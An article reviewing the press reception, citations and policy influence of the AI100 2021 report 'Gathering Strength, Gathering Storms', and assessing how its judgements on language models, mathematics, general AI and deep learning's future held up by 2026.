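# Reception and influence of the AI100 2021 report, "Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms"

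## The 2021 report and how it differed from the 2016 report

*Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* is the second report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project that assesses AI and its effects on people. A panel of 17 researchers led by Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, wrote the report, which came out on 16 September 2021. The first report appeared in September 2016, and the third is the 2026 report. AI100 now has a new panel answer the same set of questions every five years.

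AI100 grew out of a panel on the long-term future of AI. Eric Horvitz, who later became Microsoft's chief scientific officer, set up the panel while he was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in 2008 and 2009. It had separate groups on near-term issues, more speculative outcomes, and law and ethics. Horvitz thought many of their questions were too large for a single study. In *Reflections and Framing*, the memo that set out AI100, Horvitz (2014) wrote that a university looked like the "most stable and nurturing host" for a programme lasting a century. He took the idea to Stanford early in 2014, and the university accepted it that June.

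Horvitz and his wife, Mary, created the endowment that funds AI100, according to Stanford News' *Stanford-hosted study examines how AI might affect urban life in 2030*. A Standing Committee with rotating membership oversees the project, decides what each report should cover, recruits a chair and afterwards shares the findings with people who might use them. A new Study Panel forms for each report and spends about a year writing it. The project also gave rise to the AI Index, an annual statistical report on AI. By 2021 the Index had become an independent initiative at Stanford, according to Zhang, Mishra and colleagues' *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*.

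### The 2016 report and its reception

The first panel, chaired by Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had to work quickly. Stone and Barbara Grosz of Harvard, who chaired the Standing Committee, recalled in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) that the committee had expected several years of preparation, but realised within months that AI was entering daily life too quickly for that. The panel brainstormed online, drafted its sections in one day in February 2016 and published its report on 1 September.

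AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) considers how AI would affect life in a typical North American city by 2030, a scope the committee chose to keep the study manageable. It covers eight domains: transport, home and service robots, healthcare, education, low-resource communities, public safety and security, employment, and entertainment. In each, the panel looked back 15 years and forward 15. The panel credited much of the recent progress to deep learning, which is machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks trained on large amounts of data. But it stressed that every application still took years of specialised work, and it saw no "general purpose" AI.

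The 2016 panel also wanted to reassure the public. It found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" and thought a race of superhuman robots was probably impossible. It warned that if society met AI mainly with fear and suspicion, the resulting missteps could slow the technology or drive it underground, and impede work on making it safe, and that ill-judged regulation would be "a tragic mistake".

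Press coverage of the 2016 report often repeated its reassurances, as in Digital Trends' *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won't try to kill us*. A more probing article, *MIT Technology Review*'s *AI Wants to Be Your Bro, Not Your Foe* (2016), included objections from two people who worry about advanced AI. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who leads the Future of Life Institute, agreed with the panel about the opportunities but thought it might have dismissed the risk of unforeseen technological shifts too hastily. He called the panel's claim about superhuman robots controversial. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, accepted that there was no imminent threat but questioned whether the outlook was too rosy.

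In the preface to the 2021 report, AI100 says that the popular press covered the 2016 report widely, that the report influenced discussions on government advisory boards and at workshops in several countries, and that teachers used it in AI courses. This is the project's own account of its success, and the preface gives no examples. It does link to Grosz and Stone's article, so the two may well be the same account.

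Some of the article's claims can be checked. There is little reason to doubt the press coverage, since Grosz and Stone list the *New York Times*, the *Christian Science Monitor*, NPR, the BBC and CBC radio. The evidence of influence on governments is weaker. They wrote that the 2016 report "helped shape" a series of workshops sponsored by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the reports that followed from them. Their source is a White House blog post of 12 October 2016, only six weeks after AI100 published. Terah Lyons, who co-wrote the post, later sat on the 2021 panel. In February 2017 Finland's prime minister invited Stone to speak at the announcement of a national AI strategy. This shows that a government wanted to hear from AI100, but not what it did with what it heard. Grosz and Stone say only that AI classes were using the report "in various ways".

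*A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019), which came from outside the AI100 project, called the AI100 study a thorough review of the state of the art and said the roadmap "builds on and extends" that study. So people planning American AI research used the 2016 report. The evidence that it affected government policy comes largely from the people who made it.

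### How the second panel worked

Some readers of the 2016 report pointed out that its authors came from too few disciplines and places. Grosz and Stone conceded this and attributed it to the schedule. In response, the Standing Committee added members from ethics and the social sciences and invited proposals for preparatory workshops. It received more than 100 proposals from around the world and funded two workshops, which took place in 2019.

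The "Prediction in Practice" workshop examined AI predictions of human behaviour, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, in settings where the data leave out the social circumstances that shape people's decisions. "Coding Caring" examined the use of AI in caring for other people and how gender and labour relations affect it. Karen Levy, an organiser of the first workshop, and Morgan Currie, an organiser of the second, later joined the Study Panel.

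That panel began work in mid-autumn 2020 and, because of the pandemic, never met in person. It had 14 questions to answer. Two came out of the workshops (WQ1 and WQ2), and the other 12 were "standing questions" (SQ1 to SQ12), which the committee hoped later panels would answer again. The standing questions include "What are the most important advances in AI?" and "What are the ..." Others concern the prospects for more general AI, public opinion, the role of governments and the state of knowledge about human intelligence. The intended readers were the same four groups as in 2016: the general public, industry, governments, and AI researchers with their institutions and funders.

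The standing questions were the committee's main innovation. AI100's preface traces them to Horvitz's remark that it takes at least two points to define a line. In a statement that UT Austin published with the report, Stone, who by then chaired the Standing Committee, argued that AI100 was distinctive because insiders wrote its reports and each report belonged to a century-long series. He said a fixed set of questions, which panels would re-evaluate every five years, would give later authors "a wonderful template".

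The 2016 format shows why Horvitz thought one necessary. Of the 2016 report's eight domains, the 2021 panel covered advances in only three: transport, home and service robots, and healthcare. It discussed education mainly in terms of the need to teach people about AI, and low-resource communities, public safety and entertainment mostly as areas where AI caused concern. The two reports therefore offer little basis for tracing a trend in, say, AI tutoring from 2016 to 2021. By Horvitz's test, the 2021 report supplied only the first data point for a trend, and the second had to come from the 2026 report.

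### What changed in scope and tone

The geographical scope widened from North American cities in the 2016 report to people and societies worldwide in the 2021 report. The geographical makeup of the panel changed less. Three of the 17 panellists in 2016 worked at institutions outside the United States (in India, Israel and Canada), compared with five in 2021 (two in Britain and one each in Canada, Japan and Australia).

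The 2016 panel consisted mostly of AI researchers, with a few scholars of law, policy and economics whom AI100 described as "AI-savvy". Judging by the biographies in the 2021 report, nine members of the 2021 panel trained outside computing and robotics, including a philosopher, a psychologist, a political scientist and two sociologists with law degrees.

The 2016 report did not cover military AI, although Horvitz's founding memo had listed warfare among the topics worth studying. AI100 attributed the omission to the report's focus on cities. None of the 2021 standing questions mentioned military AI either, but the second panel used it as a key case study in answering SQ7, on what governments should do. According to the preface, opinions on the subject were still evolving.

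The 2021 panel wrote about risk with more urgency than the 2016 panel. "It is now urgent to think seriously about the downsides and risks", it wrote in its conclusion, citing problems that already existed: deepfakes, unaccountable algorithms, and systems that learn old prejudices from historical data. The panel observed that the 2016 report had tended to balance each potential harm with an abstract picture of a better future that careful deployment could bring. By 2021, it thought, many of those harms were no longer hypothetical.

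In healthcare, for example, the 2016 panel wanted to remove "overbearing" policy and regulatory obstacles to medical AI, while the 2021 panel saw an "urgent need to slow down" with AI caregiving and to require approval before such products reach the market. The contrast is a little unfair, because the first passage concerns clinical software and the second concerns care robots and home monitoring, but the attitude to regulation has plainly changed. The 2021 panel suggested that its report was only superficially more supportive of regulation, since both panels favoured smart rules and opposed uninformed ones.

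The new urgency was mainly about systems already in use. Both panels held that general AI did not yet exist, and the second thought it was still far off. In his memo, Horvitz had also asked whether people might one day lose control of AI systems, a question the first panel largely dismissed. AI100's leaders returned to it in *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), which includes catastrophic outcomes, such as "irrevocable losses of human control", among its ten priorities for AI.

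### The annotations on the 2016 report

The last eight pages of the 2021 report, starting on page 75, contain the second panel's annotations on the 2016 report. In each one, the panel comments on how a phrase from that report looked five years later. Online, readers can turn on the annotations and see them beside the original text. Horvitz had asked in his memo how well people had predicted advances in AI, and with these annotations AI100 began to examine its own record.

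The annotation of the 2016 report was not an independent audit, because Julie Shah, an MIT roboticist who served on both panels, led the work, and Stone, who had chaired the first panel, oversaw the second. The annotators also chose which phrases to discuss and did not tally what the report got right and wrong, but they were fairly candid.

The first panel was most clearly wrong about self-driving cars. It wrote that autonomous transport would "soon be commonplace" and might arrive suddenly enough to surprise the public. It also cited a *Business Insider* prediction that self-driving cars would be in wide use by 2020, which the second panel rightly called "overly optimistic, in retrospect". The more important correction was to the first panel's own judgement that the change might be sudden. The second panel expected driverless taxis and delivery vehicles to spread city by city, more like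 the gradual switch to flat-screen televisions than the rapid one to smartphones. It cited Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and member of the first panel, who predicted that AI-driven taxi services would reach 50 of the 100 largest cities no earlier than 2028.

Other annotations reframed problems that the 2016 panel had raised. That panel had written at length about AI's need to gain public trust, particularly in low-resource communities. The 2021 panel objected that this made the main obstacle sound like persuading people to accept help. It wanted the people a system would affect to take part early in its design, so that the system deserved their trust. The 2016 panel had also worried about keeping prejudice out of the data, but the 2021 panel pointed to all the human choices that go into building a machine-learning system and doubted that technical fixes alone could solve the problem of bias.

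Some of the 2021 panel's comments on the 2016 report are very short. The first panel had imagined media conglomerates acting as "Big Brothers" that could control which ideas and experiences reach particular individuals, and wondered whether society would find ways to stop them from emerging. The second panel replied, "Arguably, they emerged". The 2016 report had also made three policy recommendations: build technical expertise in government, remove obstacles to research on AI's fairness and social effects, and fund more interdisciplinary study of those effects. The second panel said only that these "remain great suggestions". It judged the first panel's concern about widespread disruption of the labour market premature, though still worth attention.

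The first panel had been too cautious about language. In 2016 it wrote that deep learning was making "significant inroads" into speech and text. Five years later the annotators counted those inroads among the most dramatic advances in AI, and named GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. GPT-3 is a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict what comes next from very large amounts of text, and can then write, answer questions and produce code. It owed much of its ability to scaling, which means improving AI systems by training them with more computing power and data. The second panel still agreed with the first about the direction of research. The first panel had expected older, more explicitly designed methods to return as the limits of pure deep learning became clear, and the annotators thought this might already be starting to happen.

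## Press coverage and citations since September 2021

Brown University, where Littman taught, announced the report on the day it came out. In *New report assesses progress and risks of artificial intelligence* (2021), the university's news office wrote that AI had reached "a critical turning point in its evolution". Littman explained that in five years AI had gone from research labs to "something that's out in society affecting people's lives", a remark that other outlets later repeated. He called the change exciting and thought the next task was to get the benefits while keeping the risks down.

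Many of the examples in the release are everyday products. Littman's example was the background image in a video call, which requires software to separate a person from whatever is behind them. A lab might have managed this five years earlier, but it could not have run in real time on everybody's computer. The release also covers the risks of deliberate misuse, such as deepfakes and bots that manipulate public debate, and of the "aura of neutrality" that leads people to accept biased AI decisions as objective. It says the panel did not envision superintelligent machines taking over the world.

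Only Littman, Stone and Horvitz comment on the report in Brown's release, so the praise in it comes from the project's own leaders. Two other universities published nearly the same text. Stanford HAI's *New Report Assesses Progress and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), from the Institute for Human-Centered AI, which hosts AI100, credits Kevin Stacey of Brown. UT Austin's *As AI Becomes Ubiquitous, There are Risks, Says New AI100 Report* (2021), from Stone's university, opens with Brown's first sentence, adding a few words to say that this was the second assessment in five years.

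### What journalists kept and what they added

GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, covered the report the same day. Its article largely follows the press release, repeating the claim about a turning point, Littman's remark about the lab and most of the risks. It adds a comparison with the 2016 report, a warning that pattern-recognition systems can invade privacy by combining data from several sources, and an emailed response from Oren Etzioni, a member of the 2016 panel.

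The French trade publication ActuIA seems to have worked largely from GeekWire's article. Both say that a standing committee prepared the report "in collaboration with" the 17 panellists, which is slightly wrong because the committee set the questions and the panel wrote the answers. ActuIA also quoted Gillian Hadfield, who directed the Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto, on the differences between the two reports. Her comments also appear in the institute's *New report from AI100 Study Panel examines biggest promises*, where she said that the first report "treated risks and challenges only briefly" and that a key shift was much greater concern about them. The institute stated that Hadfield sat on the 2021 panel and had led its answer on grand challenges (SQ3). ActuIA left this out, so its readers could easily have taken her for an independent expert.

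Two larger outlets did their own interviews and published rather different stories. Axios' *When AI breaks bad* (2021), published two days after the report, opened with the turning point and went on to discuss harm. Axios interviewed Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, whom it wrongly placed on the Standing Committee (he was on the Study Panel). It also reported that week's news that a new paper had found the largest language models often repeat falsehoods, and that Australia was about to let police in two states use facial recognition to check that people in Covid quarantine were at home. Walsh complained that the Australian move had happened "without any debate".

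Axios connected the Australian plan to "techno-solutionism", the panel's word for treating AI as a cure-all when it is one tool among many. The word appears in the report but not in the release, so Axios drew on more than the announcement. ActuIA also used the term.

In a *Fortune* newsletter, *A.I. avoids a long, cold winter*, Vanian (2021) was much less impressed by AI's progress. He measured it against the hopes of 2016 and concluded that AI "still has a long way to go". Companies were testing self-driving cars in only a few cities, and a well-known maker of pizza robots had moved into food packaging. Littman told him that the field had "dodged our first threat of an A.I. winter", a collapse in funding after AI fails to meet expectations. Avoiding one is a more modest achievement than reaching a critical turning point, and Littman was a source for both stories. Vanian wrote that the new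 language systems could not reason, but might help call-centre workers identify customers' problems.

Other publications chose the parts that suited their readers. Analytics India Magazine's *Dangers Of Artificial Intelligence* focused on the risks. ZDNet, which covers business technology, ran an article on the report, and Kathleen Martin reposted the article's opening on a forum for IT workers. The article's lesson for companies was that AI succeeds when it augments people's work as well as automating it. AIhub's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)* (2021) listed the 14 questions and the subheadings under each without interpreting them, which made it a better guide to the report's contents than most of the news articles.

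The press coverage left out some of the panel's arguments. The release warned that biased decisions can look objective, and Axios repeated the warning with loans and insurance as its examples. But GeekWire, Axios and *Fortune* all omitted the panel's further concern about software that estimates whether a defendant will commit future crimes. Courts might treat such an estimate as a near certainty, which even the designers of these tools had warned against. This problem would remain even if the software had no bias. Developers could make the software report how confident it is in each prediction, but the panel doubted that this would be enough.

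*The Brown Daily Herald*, the student newspaper at Littman's university, reported the most about how the panel had worked. Its December 2021 article, *AI100 report hones in on latest social, ethical issues around artificial intelligence*, described a dispute over military AI. Littman said the panel included outspoken advocates for using it and others for banning it, and that they eventually found common ground. He had expected more conflict overall.

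Littman also told the paper that he had changed his mind about care robots. He had once worked on a grant proposal for robots that would help people live independently at home for longer, when he felt researchers were pushing to release new applications as quickly as possible. He now saw the complexity "much more clearly". He was more critical of recommendation algorithms, which researchers had built with largely good intentions but which had become "a little bit monstrous". Littman chaired the second report, and his growing caution helps explain why it was warier than the first.

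### Etzioni's objection and the lack of harsher critics

The most substantial criticism in the press came from Etzioni, who in 2021 ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, and had no part in the second report. His email to GeekWire was mostly complimentary. He thought the report contained a great deal of work and insight by top experts from inside and outside the field, and he liked its measured, scholarly tone, saying that it "eschews sensationalism". He agreed with the panel about the prospects for collaboration between humans and AI, the need for AI literacy, and the essential role of academia and non-profits as a non-commercial voice.

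Etzioni objected to the panel's statement that AI's economic significance had so far been "comparatively small", particularly relative to expectations. He thought this might understate the impact, because AI is often "a component technology" in products from Apple, Amazon, Google and other large companies. If a company uses AI to choose which advertisements people see or which products to recommend, it records the resulting income as advertising or retail sales, not as income from AI.

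Brown's own release gives him some support. Its examples of AI in daily life include film recommendations, video-call backgrounds and the lane-departure warnings that were standard on most new cars, all of which are parts of other products. Demand from business was also strong. Russ Altman, a Stanford bioengineer on AI100's committee, told Vanian that chief executives at every biomedical and biotech company were telling their technology chiefs to have an AI strategy. But he joked that some executives "can't spell A.I.", and having a strategy doesn't mean a company is earning a return on AI.

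Etzioni's argument is weaker against the second half of the panel's statement, the comparison with expectations. AI could be in every phone and still have earned less than investors had hoped in 2016. He also did not estimate how much AI added to the products he had in mind. He raised a reasonable doubt about the panel's judgement but did not show it was wrong. Axios had quoted the same judgement without comment. ActuIA reprinted Etzioni's objection and predicted that the 2026 report would discuss economics more explicitly.

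Harsher criticism of the 2021 report is hard to find. In 2016, Tegmark and Russell publicly questioned whether the first panel was too relaxed about advanced AI. The main coverage of the 2021 report included no comparable complaint, although there were grounds for one. According to AIhub's list, the panel's answer on the most pressing dangers (SQ10) had four parts: techno-solutionism, a statistical approach to justice, disinformation and its threat to democracy, and discrimination and risk in medicine. None of these headings concerns long-term or catastrophic risk.

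Liz Sonenberg, a member of the Standing Committee, and Walsh defended that emphasis in an article for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, and disclosed their roles. *Artificial intelligence is now part of our everyday lives* (Sonenberg and Walsh, 2021) reported that the panel considered worries about superintelligent machines "still premature". The panel's main concern was incompetent machines that are less intelligent than people. The World Economic Forum republished the article the same month.

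They also asked GPT-3 to summarise the report and thought it did "a pretty good job". The summary is fluent, but it includes the nonsensical claim that the AI systems used in healthcare are often far better than anything "that could be built by a human".

Journalists' choice of sources probably explains much of the lack of criticism. GeekWire, ActuIA, Axios, *Fortune* and the *Herald* quoted a total of seven people on the report: Littman, Stone, Etzioni, Hadfield, Walsh, Altman and Steven Sloman, a cognitive scientist on the panel. All seven had served on an AI100 panel or committee, though Etzioni was the closest to an outsider. The friendly coverage is therefore poor evidence of what other AI researchers thought, and even weaker evidence of the views of people who worried mainly about catastrophic risk.

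### Use by researchers and teachers

AI100's members did much to bring the report to other researchers. Altman, Stone and Littman planned to broadcast an online seminar twice on 28 September 2021. Littman later gave a seminar on the report at Stanford HAI, and on 27 February 2022 he presented its findings in an invited talk at AAAI's annual conference. The invitation shows that the organisers of a major AI conference thought the report deserved their members' attention, but not that anyone changed their research because of it.

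The Computing Community Consortium, which works with American computing researchers to set long-term research goals, also announced the report. In *Second Report from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Wright (2021) called the study "unique" for being written by insiders and for being longitudinal. The wording comes almost entirely from AI100's own preface, so it is hardly an outside endorsement. Wright even kept the "Second" that introduces the preface's second reason but dropped the "First". The notice is a much weaker sign of influence than the 2019 research roadmap, which the consortium helped to produce and which built on the first AI100 report.

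Littman posted the AI100 report on arXiv, where AI researchers share their papers, on 27 October 2022, more than 13 months after its publication. The abstract describes every panellist as "deeply rooted in AI research", whereas Brown's release had emphasized that almost half were social scientists. The posting put the report into a form that researchers are used to citing. It also gave the report a second date, so anyone counting its citations has to look for both the 2021 and the 2022 versions.

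A citation of the 2021 report does not necessarily show much influence. For example, the 2024 article on ten priorities for AI by Horvitz and colleagues cites it as part of AI100's history, not in support of any particular recommendation. The report is fourth in a list of six references, next to Horvitz's founding memo and the 2016 report. The article was also citing its own writers' project, since Horvitz founded AI100 and his three co-authors were the past, present and next chairs of its Standing Committee.

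The article is more useful as evidence of how the thinking of AI100's leaders had developed by 2024. Some of their priorities continue themes from the 2021 report, including disinformation and the relationship between universities and industry. Others go well beyond the four dangers the panel chose. The leaders wanted researchers to study the sudden new abilities that can appear as models grow, people's psychological dependence on AI companions, and the possible use of AI to design fast-spreading pathogens. They also regretted the growing divide between people who focus on AI's short-term effects and those who focus on its long-term ones, and argued that both were critically important.

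There is a little evidence that the report has been used in teaching. Dave Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon who works on AI education in schools, recommended it to a mailing list on that subject within three days of its release. His message, *interesting takes from the AI100 study* (Touretzky, 2021), directed readers to the standing questions, which he called "the most interesting bits". The question-and-answer format probably helped, since a teacher could use one answer without assigning all 82 pages. In autumn 2023, Peter Stone, who had chaired the committee that commissioned the report, included it in the readings for a course he taught at UT Austin.

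### Governments and the confusion with the AI Index

Walsh told Axios that the report was "effectively the IPCC for the AI community", and he and Sonenberg made the same comparison in their article. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for the world's governments. In both projects, experts assess a large subject every few years, but the comparison overstates AI100's official standing. Governments created the IPCC, and their representatives approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. A private endowment pays for AI100, and no government is obliged to respond to its panels' reports.

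There is no clear example of a government or parliament citing the 2021 report, or of officials changing a decision because of it. Some citations may well exist, since a passing reference in a long policy document is easy to miss. By contrast, the first report had a mention on the White House blog and an invitation from Finland's prime minister within six months. The *Brown Daily Herald* still used the Finnish invitation as its example when it described AI100's reach in December 2021.

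The nearest thing to policy use of the AI100 report is an entry in the online library of FinRegLab, an American non-profit that studies technology and financial regulation. In its summary, FinRegLab stresses the legal and regulatory challenges of using AI responsibly and quotes the panel's call for "sustained investment of time and resources" by governments. AI100 had named loan approvals as one of the areas where AI affects people's lives, which helps explain FinRegLab's interest. The entry recommends the report as reading but does not use it to argue for a rule.

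People can also spread a report's influence. Horvitz was on the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology when he and his colleagues published their priorities in 2024, so he had a direct way to present AI100's ideas to the White House. His membership alone is not evidence that he used the 2021 report this way.

Anyone tracing the report's influence on policy could also confuse it with the AI Index. Stanford HAI housed both projects, and each published a report in 2021, the Index in March and AI100 in September. Zhang and colleagues list two people who worked on AI100, Barbara Grosz and Terah Lyons, as members of the Index's steering committee.

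The AI Index publishes statistics, while AI100's panels offer judgements, so an official who cites "Stanford's 2021 AI report" for a figure on investment or the number of AI papers almost certainly means the Index. Horvitz and colleagues reference the two separately, but they also count the creation of the Index among AI100's achievements. That is fair, and a government that relies on the Index therefore benefits from AI100's work, though it isn't drawing on the conclusions of Littman's panel.

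## How its statements on language models and deep learning held up

The 2021 report came out a little over 14 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the panel was writing about language models just before most people heard of them. It described the technology of the time mostly accurately. It was less accurate about where the technology was heading, and its clearest mistake was to suggest, in SQ12, that the dominance of deep learning might be ending.

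### Language models and chat

In its answer on the most important advances (SQ2), AI100's panel wrote that people often could not tell news stories, poems, fiction and computer code generated by models such as GPT-3 from human writing. This was right in 2021, and the output of language models has since become even harder to distinguish.

The panel added that the models "do not exhibit deep understanding" of the texts they process, and that this fundamentally limited their use in many sensitive applications. This claim is too vague to score because the panel never said how anyone would recognise deep understanding. Its more specific evidence was that some models had reached superhuman scores on question-answering tests by exploiting accidental patterns in the tests, but did much worse than people on questions that came up naturally.

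There is still a gap between models' test scores and their everyday competence. Models now outperform human baselines on PhD-level science questions but still fail at simple tasks such as reading an analogue clock, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns*. So the panel was right to warn about reliability. Its word "fundamentally" was probably too strong, since developers have made the models useful for far more than the panel expected without replacing the basic approach.

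The panel was also partly right about chat. In its summary of SQ9, on AI's most promising opportunities, it wrote that summarisation and interactive chat "have great potential". Its full answer was more modest. The panel hoped these tools would give people a wider range of information and help break filter bubbles. It mentioned GPT-3 only at the end of the paragraph, as "nascent progress" in text generation that was not yet reliable or accurate but might make the interactions feel more natural. It did not foresee that the language model itself would become the product, answering questions and writing code. In SQ3 it had listed interactive settings among the places where GPT-3 was especially likely to go wrong.

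OpenAI made chat work well enough by further training a successor to GPT-3 on people's judgements of its answers. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), generative AI had reached nearly 53% of the population by 2026, spreading faster than the personal computer or the internet had. The panel deserves credit for naming chat at all, but it gave no date or scale, and "great potential" could also have described a much smaller success.

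### Mathematics

In SQ3, on grand challenges, the panel revisited a list that AI pioneer Raj Reddy set out in 1988. It considered several of his challenges fully or largely solved, including a world-champion chess machine and a translating telephone. It listed mathematical discovery as still open, explaining in a footnote that software could check proofs and find some by brute force but could not yet come up with a novel, interesting conjecture and prove it in a way that people understand.

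That statement was correct in 2021, but nobody on the panel suggested how soon it would be out of date. The panel described in detail a related challenge, which was for an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, within the human time limit and with solutions that a program could check in ten minutes. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in the time allowed. They wrote their proofs in prose for people to grade, so they did not meet the automatic-checking condition, but they clearly had the mathematical ability that the challenge was meant to test.

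In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar award. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and the computer-checked proof shows that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Todd (2026) recounts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. On any ordinary reading, mathematical discovery is no longer an open challenge. However, people had posed the Navier–Stokes problem, so solving it did not require AI to think of an interesting conjecture, which was half of what the panel's footnote asked for.

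It would be unfair to fault the panel for this statement. Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and writes about AI forecasts, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. They had seen three more years of progress than the panel and were still wrong by almost three decades. Todd's own estimate was a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027.

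### General AI and the physical world

In SQ5, on the prospects for more general AI, the panel picked out the right technology and gave a fair account of how today's general-purpose models got started. It described the transformer, the neural network design behind GPT-3, and the practice of training it to fill in missing words, which needs no human-written labels. The panel called this a promising tool for building more general systems. Transformers already worked on text, images and protein structures, and could take on new tasks with little or no retraining.

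The panel's doubts about AI without a body have held up less well, though it worded them more confidently and more broadly in its summary than in its full answer. In the summary, it wrote that AI systems "will likely remain very far from human abilities" unless they are more tightly coupled to the physical world. In the full answer, it wrote that AI was still very far from people in common sense, causal reasoning and analogy, and that without such coupling it would "perhaps" never gain common sense or general intelligence.

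The summary's version was wrong for a wide range of abilities. Models that learned mostly from text, images and code can now beat human baselines in science and solve problems that had defeated mathematicians. The full answer's version cannot be scored, because it has no date and there is no agreed test for common sense. The clocks could be cited as evidence for it, but it could also be argued that a model that sees photographs already has some contact with the physical world, and the panel did not say how much contact would count.

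The panel also wrote in SQ3 that to create significantly more powerful systems "we will need to teach them to understand causal relationships". Developers have since created such systems without first solving causality as a separate problem. Whether the models learned some understanding of cause and effect from their training data is still disputed, so the panel may have been right that AI needed this understanding but wrong that people would have to teach it. A few lines later, the panel more cautiously left open whether a system could learn good causal models from text alone.

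### The end of deep learning's dominance

In SQ12, the panel considered whether "building in how we think" works as an engineering strategy in the long run, which it treated as AI's version of the nature-nurture debate. Richard Sutton, a leading researcher on systems that learn from rewards, had argued in 2019 that general methods that exploit computation work best in the end, "and by a large margin". He pointed to chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where programs that relied on search or learning had overtaken those built on human expertise. Rodney Brooks replied that all of AI's successes had also needed much human ingenuity.

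The AI100 panel placed the answer somewhere between general methods, such as deep learning, and hand-designed ones, but it thought the field was moving back towards the latter. It listed six limits on general methods: slower improvement in chips, the growth of models, environmental impact, scarce data, brittleness, and a poor grasp of meaning. The panel wrote that these limits were already starting to drive researchers back to specialised components, and that "the recent dominance of deep learning may be coming to an end".

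The panel called the growth in computation used for the largest training runs "unsupportable", and it was right that the rate could not last. OpenAI had calculated that this computation had doubled roughly every three and a half months since 2012. According to the panel, processing power no longer doubled even every two years or so, as it had under Moore's Law. At the rate OpenAI calculated, computation would grow more than 140,000-fold in five years, compared with less than sixfold under Moore's Law.

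But slower growth in computation didn't mean that the method was near its end. Computation could still grow a lot, and companies could get more of it by buying more chips as well as by waiting for faster ones. They did so on a scale that the 2026 panel calls unprecedented. The 2021 panel also conflated computation with model size. A developer can use extra computation to train a model of the same size on more text. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and was trained on much more text, outperformed GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

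The panel also observed that deep learning often needs thousands or millions of examples, and that many problems have too few. For instance, surgeons had performed only a few hundred heart-lung transplants worldwide, not enough to train a model to predict which ones will succeed. This is a real difficulty for specialised problems, but it didn't imply that models trained on general text were about to stop improving. The panel's answer to SQ5 included a partial remedy, since a model already trained on a large body of general data may need only a few examples of a new task.

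"Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms" gave environmental impact the least weight, noting that a few thousand dollars would offset the carbon from training GPT-3. Five years later, AI's demand for energy and fresh water has become a serious concern, so the report probably underrated this problem.

Brittleness was a better objection. Changing a single pixel could make an image-recognition system classify a bus as a banana, and odd failures of this kind persist. The panel's example of systems failing to grasp meaning was weaker. Google Translate would translate both "the keyboard is dead" and "the keyboard is alive" but does not address why only the first metaphor works. A program that only translates can't show whether it could explain a metaphor, so the example is little evidence of what language models in general could learn.

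The 2026 panel credited scaling with the main advances in generative AI since 2021 (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). That is nearly the opposite of what SQ12 led readers to expect. Yet the panel also found that scaling is now running into limits, because new, high-quality data is getting scarce and computation for the most advanced models costs too much (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*).

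This mostly does not vindicate SQ12. The shortage in 2026 is of fresh material for models already trained on enormous amounts, whereas the 2021 panel was worried about transplants. The proposed way forward is different too. Smith describes a shift towards reasoning and "inference-time compute", letting a model do more computation while it works on an answer. That is still deep learning and a general method that exploits computation, as Sutton recommended.

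Part of the 2021 argument has held up. According to Constantin, the 2026 panel also expects smarter algorithms and smaller models to matter more, which supports Brooks's point about ingenuity. The 2021 panel also saw a role for scale, writing that researchers would probably need hand-coded methods as well as "ever faster processors and bigger data".

"Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms" made its most specific prediction about neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with older methods based on explicit rules and logic. The panel thought this area might see the most progress over the next decade, which has five years left. There was already one example in 2021, when Dr. Fill, a program that combined deep learning, classical AI and knowledge about crosswords, came top in the American Crossword Puzzle Tournament. Using proof-checking software to verify AI's mathematics is arguably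 another, although the neural network finds the argument and the proof checker is a general tool with no hand-coded expertise in subjects such as fluid flow. Combining the two approaches has been useful, but deep learning is still dominant.

### What the panel could have known

The panel's own report contained the best reason to expect more from scaling. In SQ3, the panel noted that performance "appears to follow a power law", with gains that continue as models and data sets grow. One paper it cited, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), found that if data and computation are plentiful, a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, is proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger therefore has a loss about 16% lower. Each improvement is small and takes far more computation than the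 last, but Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend levelling off.

The panel left the power law out of SQ12, where it mattered most. Different people led different answers, and Gillian Hadfield led the one on grand challenges, which may be why the two answers were never reconciled. The panel should have included the power law because it was strong evidence against the conclusion in SQ12, though it did not settle the matter. It predicted lower loss but not which abilities would come with it, and a sceptic could accept it and still expect the money to run out.

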